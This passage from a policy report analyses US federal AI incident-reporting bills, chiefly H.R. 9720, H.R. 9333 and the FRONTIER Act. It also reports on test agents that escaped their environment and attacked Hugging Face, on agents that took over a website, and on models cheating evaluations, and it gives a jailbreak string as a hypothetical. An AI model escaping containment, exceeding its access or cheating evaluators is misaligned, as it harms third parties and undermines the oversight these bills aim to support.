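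The bill would also give developers the protections that H.R. 9720 lacks. Reports would be exempt from public records requests, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer. Governments couldn't use them to regulate the developer, except to address a risk to public safety or enforce the reporting rules. The developer would still be liable for the incident if someone proved the case using other information.

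The FRONTIER Act has fewer triggers and a shorter deadline. Its confidential reporting channel would also be open to the public, so a company's employees could use it. But the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that the bill has no whistleblower protections and gives the official who receives the reports no power to investigate. The official could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

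Both bills would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Moran's bill has an exception for behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to produce it, but OpenAI's test was meant to produce hacking inside the test environment, and the agents got out of that environment. The FRONTIER Act covers "loss of control" without defining it. The Canary Institute reads the phrase as including any model that breaks out of its test environment.

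The report's due date is harder to determine, because both deadlines run from when the developer knows enough. If that was 20 July, OpenAI's public statement a day later came before both deadlines. But according to CyberScoop's account of the technical report, agents had reached the internet through the package service by 26 May. On 4 July, after the service failed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked credentials. If OpenAI understood at that point what its agents had done, the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would have ended on 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Moran's seven days would have ended on 11 July, during the attack. Even an early report might not have stopped the attack, since the FRONTIER Act requires the official only to review the report.

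### Whether people report without a duty

Both companies involved in the July escape disclosed it without a legal order, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These disclosures run counter to the usual argument for mandatory reporting, which is that companies keep embarrassing events to themselves. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

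But OpenAI spoke publicly only after Hugging Face, the victim, had done so, and it is unclear what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Mission Local describes an earlier case, from May, in which autonomous agents took over a German website. The public learned of OpenAI's link to it from Reuters. OpenAI also let outside researchers study the July events, but only for an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Existing public databases can't fill such gaps because they mostly collect incidents reported in the media, and FAS thinks these are probably a small fraction of the total.

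Voluntary disclosure can also hurt a company. After OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. H.R. 9720 would not have removed this disadvantage.

Aviation offers a partial model for voluntary reporting. According to the Canary Institute, people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always escape discipline, so they have little reason to hide it. Voluntary reporting works there because Congress and regulators protect people who report, and because the National Transportation Safety Board has subpoena power when it investigates a crash.

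The government created the Cyber Safety Review Board on the same model in 2022, without subpoena power or a basis in statute. The board produced a well-regarded investigation of a breach at Microsoft, but the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while the board was investigating another breach.

Mandatory reporting also has problems. California's law has been in force since January, but the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Moran's triggers might instead produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to deceive an evaluator during ordinary testing required a report within a week, the serious cases could be hard to find. Arnold and Llerena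 suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

Mandatory reports aren't necessarily public either. California exempts its reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the FRONTIER Act provides only for an annual summary without names, starting in 2028. The public might learn less from a confidential filing than it did from two companies' blog posts in July.

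The 2026 bills also cover few organisations. Neither would have required a report from Hugging Face, as the victim, or from a hospital whose diagnostic software had started missing tumours. H.R. 9720 would at least have directed NIST to consider reporting "across different sectors and use cases", which would include the hospital.

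## Support, committee approval and the 2026 successor bill

The three sponsors of H.R. 9720 explained their support in a press release that Rep. Deborah Ross's office issued after the committee vote. Ross wanted "necessary guardrails" for AI and called the bill a concrete step towards safer systems. Beyer warned that attacks on AI systems could expose personal data, and said Congress must not fall behind. Obernolte argued that AI companies needed "a centralized mechanism to report potential risks", as the cybersecurity industry already had.

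Obernolte's description was more ambitious than the bill, which would only have had NIST study whether a reporting system was worth having. He also said that agreeing on how to define and handle AI risks, which the bill did provide for, would help protect critical infrastructure.

In committee, Obernolte pointed to the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the hack of Change Healthcare and the faulty CrowdStrike software that crashed computers around the world. CyberScoop reported that he thought the danger was greater with AI systems because they are "less deterministic" (the same input can produce different results) and less well understood. CrowdStrike is probably the best of the three examples for this bill, because it was an accident and H.R. 9720 covered accidents as well as attacks.

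The committee's leaders in both parties also supported the bill. Lucas, the Republican chairman, said that industries worldwide rely on the NVD to remove vulnerabilities from their systems. Speaking for the Democrats in *Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2024) called the legislation "a very resourceful bill" because it built on what NIST could already do. Lofgren also said NIST would use "the same vulnerability management processes" for AI under the bill, which is only partly right, since the bill expected some AI vulnerabilities to need different processes.

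### Outside supporters

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) endorsed the bill after the committee vote. Its senior vice president, Paul Lekas, said a central repository would help companies and public bodies work together on AI security, and he welcomed the study of incident reporting (SIIA). A month later, SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024) asked the leaders of both chambers to include H.R. 9720 in a year-end package of AI legislation. The letter listed the bill among 19 items and described only its database half, in two sentences. It requested more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute, but not for the NVD.

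SIIA represents nearly 400 companies, including AI developers. The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill imposed no mandates on the private sector, so it would have cost these companies little.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, supported the bill for a reason similar to Lofgren's. Doug Calidas, who ran its work with Congress, said that H.R. 9720 and an Energy Department bill approved the same day would "put existing government infrastructure and resources to work" (MacKenzie, in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*).

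But ARI wanted much more than the bill offered. Robusto's (2025) memo for the group, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, proposed a national hub at NIST where developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could voluntarily report incidents. They could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and the law would protect employees from retaliation. The hub would also accept reports of "hazards", situations that could plausibly lead to an incident. One of Robusto's examples is a company that agreed to pay more than $2 million after Black and Hispanic applicants accused its tenant-screening algorithm of discrimination. Under H.R. 9720, the people NIST convened would have had to decide whether such a case counted as a "safety" incident.

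The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also urged Congress to pass the bill. ITIF (2024) argued that nobody systematically tracked AI failures, and that AI-specific vulnerabilities "are not the same as cybersecurity vulnerabilities". It wanted the AI Safety Institute to agree a common naming standard with other countries. (The recommendation carries a date of May 2024, four months before Ross introduced the bill. It accompanies a longer report from that month, which may explain the date.)

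ITIF and SIIA therefore both supported the bill, though they saw the problem rather differently. SIIA valued the bill for extending a system that works for ordinary software, while ITIF valued it for tracking things that system wasn't built for. H.R. 9720 fit both views because it left NIST to decide how much of AI belonged in the NVD.

### From committee approval to expiry

The House referred H.R. 9720 to the Science Committee on 20 September 2024, and the committee approved it on 25 September by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Bill Posey supported the bill but wanted tighter definitions. The committee didn't change the text, although it amended the other three bills it approved that day, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

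Axios reported that Obernolte promised to fight for "some floor time later this year". But Congress was about to break for the November election, and it would have only a few weeks afterwards before its term ended.

The committee does not appear to have filed a written report on the bill. A committee normally files one after a vote like this, and the House then places the bill on its calendar. The House's action history for H.R. 9720 ends with the vote of 25 September and lists only the introduced text and the budget estimate. House leaders never brought the bill up, though they could have done so without a report by using a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority.

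Ross had also hoped for help from the other chamber. She took the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act as a sign that "we have friends in the Senate", but that bill was much larger, and its sponsors had their own House version. SIIA's letter lists Senate counterparts for several House bills but none for H.R. 9720. Even if the House had passed the bill quickly, the Senate would have had to take up an unfamiliar bill in December.

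H.R. 9720 lapsed on 3 January 2025. Its failure is probably weak evidence about its merits, because other bills on SIIA's list failed too. Three of those, on research computing, AI literacy and the AI workforce, were back before the same committee in June 2026.

### The American Leadership in AI Act

The bill later became part of a much bigger one. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had led a House task force on AI that published its recommendations in December 2024. On 27 April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) to put those recommendations into law, according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Obernolte introduce American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The act combines more than 20 bipartisan bills on subjects from technical standards to deepfakes.

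Rep. Deborah Ross's office announced that the package included the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The office repeated its 2024 description of the bill, which said NIST would update the NVD's definitions and processes. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) includes a section 321 on voluntary vulnerability and incident tracking, with a heading close to that of H.R. 9720's main section.

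Combining a small bill with more popular ones can help it become law, but it also gives more people a say. H.R. 9720 had to go through only the Science Committee, while the package was referred to seven committees, including Judiciary and Ways and Means. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* records no action after that referral.

### Ross introduces a different bill

Ross introduced H.R. 9333 on 18 June 2026 with Beyer and Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, without waiting for the package. The official purpose of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), is to set up a programme for voluntarily reporting AI flaws and to speed up their detection. That statement of purpose doesn't mention the NVD.

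In its announcement, Rep. Deborah Ross's office praised the NVD in the same terms as before, but said NIST would now create "similar processes" for AI flaws. The office gave no reason for the change. NIST had cut back its enrichment work in April, so a bill that added AI flaws to the NVD's queue would have been harder to defend by June. That may have influenced the drafting, though specialists had also been arguing for years about whether AI problems fit the CVE system.

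Hurd argued that secure and reliable systems would help America lead in AI, and that the 2026 bill would address vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them. Beyer accurately said it would establish "a centralized reporting mechanism" for security and safety vulnerabilities. Obernolte had described H.R. 9720 in similar terms in 2024, but that description was inaccurate.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 a week later, on 25 June, along with nine other bills. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* gives the vote as 29–0. One bill tracker gives 35–0, which is the committee's figure for three other bills at the same meeting. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports dissent on only two other bills, about AI literacy and data centres.

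Before voting, the committee replaced the bill's whole text with a substitute from Ross, which the committee described as making "conforming and technical changes". It adopted no other amendment. At the same meeting, it barred foreign "countries of concern" from another bill's pilot programme on documenting AI models. Posey had asked for a similar restriction in H.R. 9720, but H.R. 9333 does not include one.

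### How the two texts compare

The table compares H.R. 9720, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, with the substitute text of H.R. 9333.

| | H.R. 9720 (2024) | H.R. 9333 (2026 substitute) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI security vulnerabilities | AI flaws, including safety problems |
| Database | NIST begins a process to update the NVD | NIST develops a national flaw database or modifies an existing one, or has a partner do so |
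| Who can run the database | NIST | NIST, universities or research institutions |
| Reporting programme | None | Voluntary reporting of flaws |
| Incident study | "Substantial" incidents only | All AI security and safety incidents |
| Bringing people together | NIST "shall convene" them | NIST "shall seek to convene" them |
| CISA's role | NIST consults it on incidents | NIST consults it on flaws and incidents |
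| Funding | All work depends on appropriations | No such condition, and no sum authorised |
| Enforcement | No new authority for NIST | No clause |
| Report to Congress | Within three years, on incidents | Within three years, on flaws, the database and incidents |

The change with the most practical effect is that NIST would have to produce a database. Under H.R. 9720, it could have met its database duty by starting a process. The House substitute says the reporting infrastructure "shall include" a national database, whether new or adapted. It sets no separate deadline for the database, but the report due after three years must describe it, so NIST would have to explain its absence if none existed.

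Under the bill, a flaw can involve a breach of any explicit or implicit policy on security, safety or "other undesirable effects". Research on how to disclose AI problems, including work by Longpre and colleagues, also uses "flaw" for faults that go beyond security.

The definition would settle several cases that are hard to handle under the CVE list. A string that makes ten companies' chatbots explain how to make a poison violates at least an implicit safety policy, as does a hospital system that miscalculates doses.

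The bill's definition doesn't specify whose policy matters. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages users to talk to it for eight hours a day. The developer may have no policy against this, and may even want it, while a parent or a psychologist would call it an undesirable effect. The words "or other undesirable effects" could cover almost any complaint about an AI system. The bill leaves NIST and the people it brings together to write the criteria for what goes into the database, and those criteria would probably matter more than the definition.

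H.R. 9333 would also require them to consider definitions of nine other terms: vulnerabilities, failure modes, accidents, failures, hazards, catastrophes, misuse, incidents and adverse events. H.R. 9720 defined "vulnerability" in its own text.

Under the substitute, NIST could still use the NVD, since it is an existing national database that NIST could choose to modify. But a separate database wouldn't depend on CVE identifiers, so it could accept a report about a model's behaviour even if every numbering authority had declined to assign it one.

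The disadvantage is that security teams would have to connect their existing tools, which read the NVD, to something new. The substitute directs NIST to consider whether the infrastructure is machine-readable and works with existing systems. Unless NIST takes both factors seriously, the database could become a website that few people check.

NIST could also hand the work to a university, a research institution or a group of them, which makes sense for an agency that can't keep up with its present database. The substitute uses the Small Business Act's definition of a research institution, which covers nonprofits but not AI companies. MITRE, a nonprofit that has run the CVE programme for years, could probably apply.

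A researcher who finds the poison string now has to notify each of the ten companies separately. H.R. 9333 would give the researcher one place to send a report, but it doesn't require whoever runs the database to pass the report on. "Coordination mechanisms" appear only among possible future updates. The substitute asks NIST to consider disclosure policies and support disclosure norms, but it leaves open when to publish a flaw that nobody has fixed. That decision is more delicate for a string that anyone can copy than for a bug that takes skill to exploit.

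NIST and its partners would take on two new tasks that might help with triage. They would support ways to measure a flaw's severity, so that developers know what to fix first, and ways to detect flaws faster. Microsoft and NIST disagreed over the severity of EchoLeak, which shows why common measures would be useful even for a fairly conventional case.

H.R. 9333 keeps the study of voluntary incident reporting almost word for word, including the question of whether tracking incidents would be worth the cost. This makes the bill slightly lopsided, because NIST would have to build a system for reporting that a chatbot could leak addresses while still studying whether to have one for reporting actual leaks. Many people would report the flaw behind an incident, so information about the incident might reach the database that way.

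The study is no longer limited to "substantial" incidents, which removes one of the undefined terms Posey objected to, although "incident" is still undefined. The people NIST convenes would instead write criteria for which incidents to track, so they would still have to make the distinction that "substantial" was meant to make.

Dropping the appropriations condition doesn't provide any money, but NIST could no longer cite the bill as permission to do nothing in a year without funding. It would have to look for the money in its existing budget. The budget office estimated that H.R. 9720 would require three employees, but that bill didn't involve building a database, so H.R. 9333 would probably cost more.

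On 25 June the committee discussed funding for a different bill, which would establish NIST's AI centre (formerly the AI Safety Institute) in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. If the centre's supporters couldn't yet agree on its budget, a smaller programme with no specified budget may have trouble getting funds.

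The missing enforcement clause matters less, because NIST would need a law to give it power over AI companies, and H.R. 9333 does not. The programme is entirely voluntary. Companies might still have liked the reassurance of such a clause, and they might have liked confidentiality even more, but the substitute does not exempt reports from public records requests, limit their use in lawsuits or protect employees who report.

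### Where H.R. 9333 stands

The full House had not voted on H.R. 9333 by mid-September 2026, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the floor. There was still no news of a vote by early December.

Because the committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously, the House could plausibly take it up under the fast procedure that H.R. 9720 never got, but the Senate would also have to pass it. Congress could instead attach it to a larger bill, as it did with the provision on the NSA's AI Security Center in the defence act of December 2024. If neither happens before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, H.R. 9333 will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.
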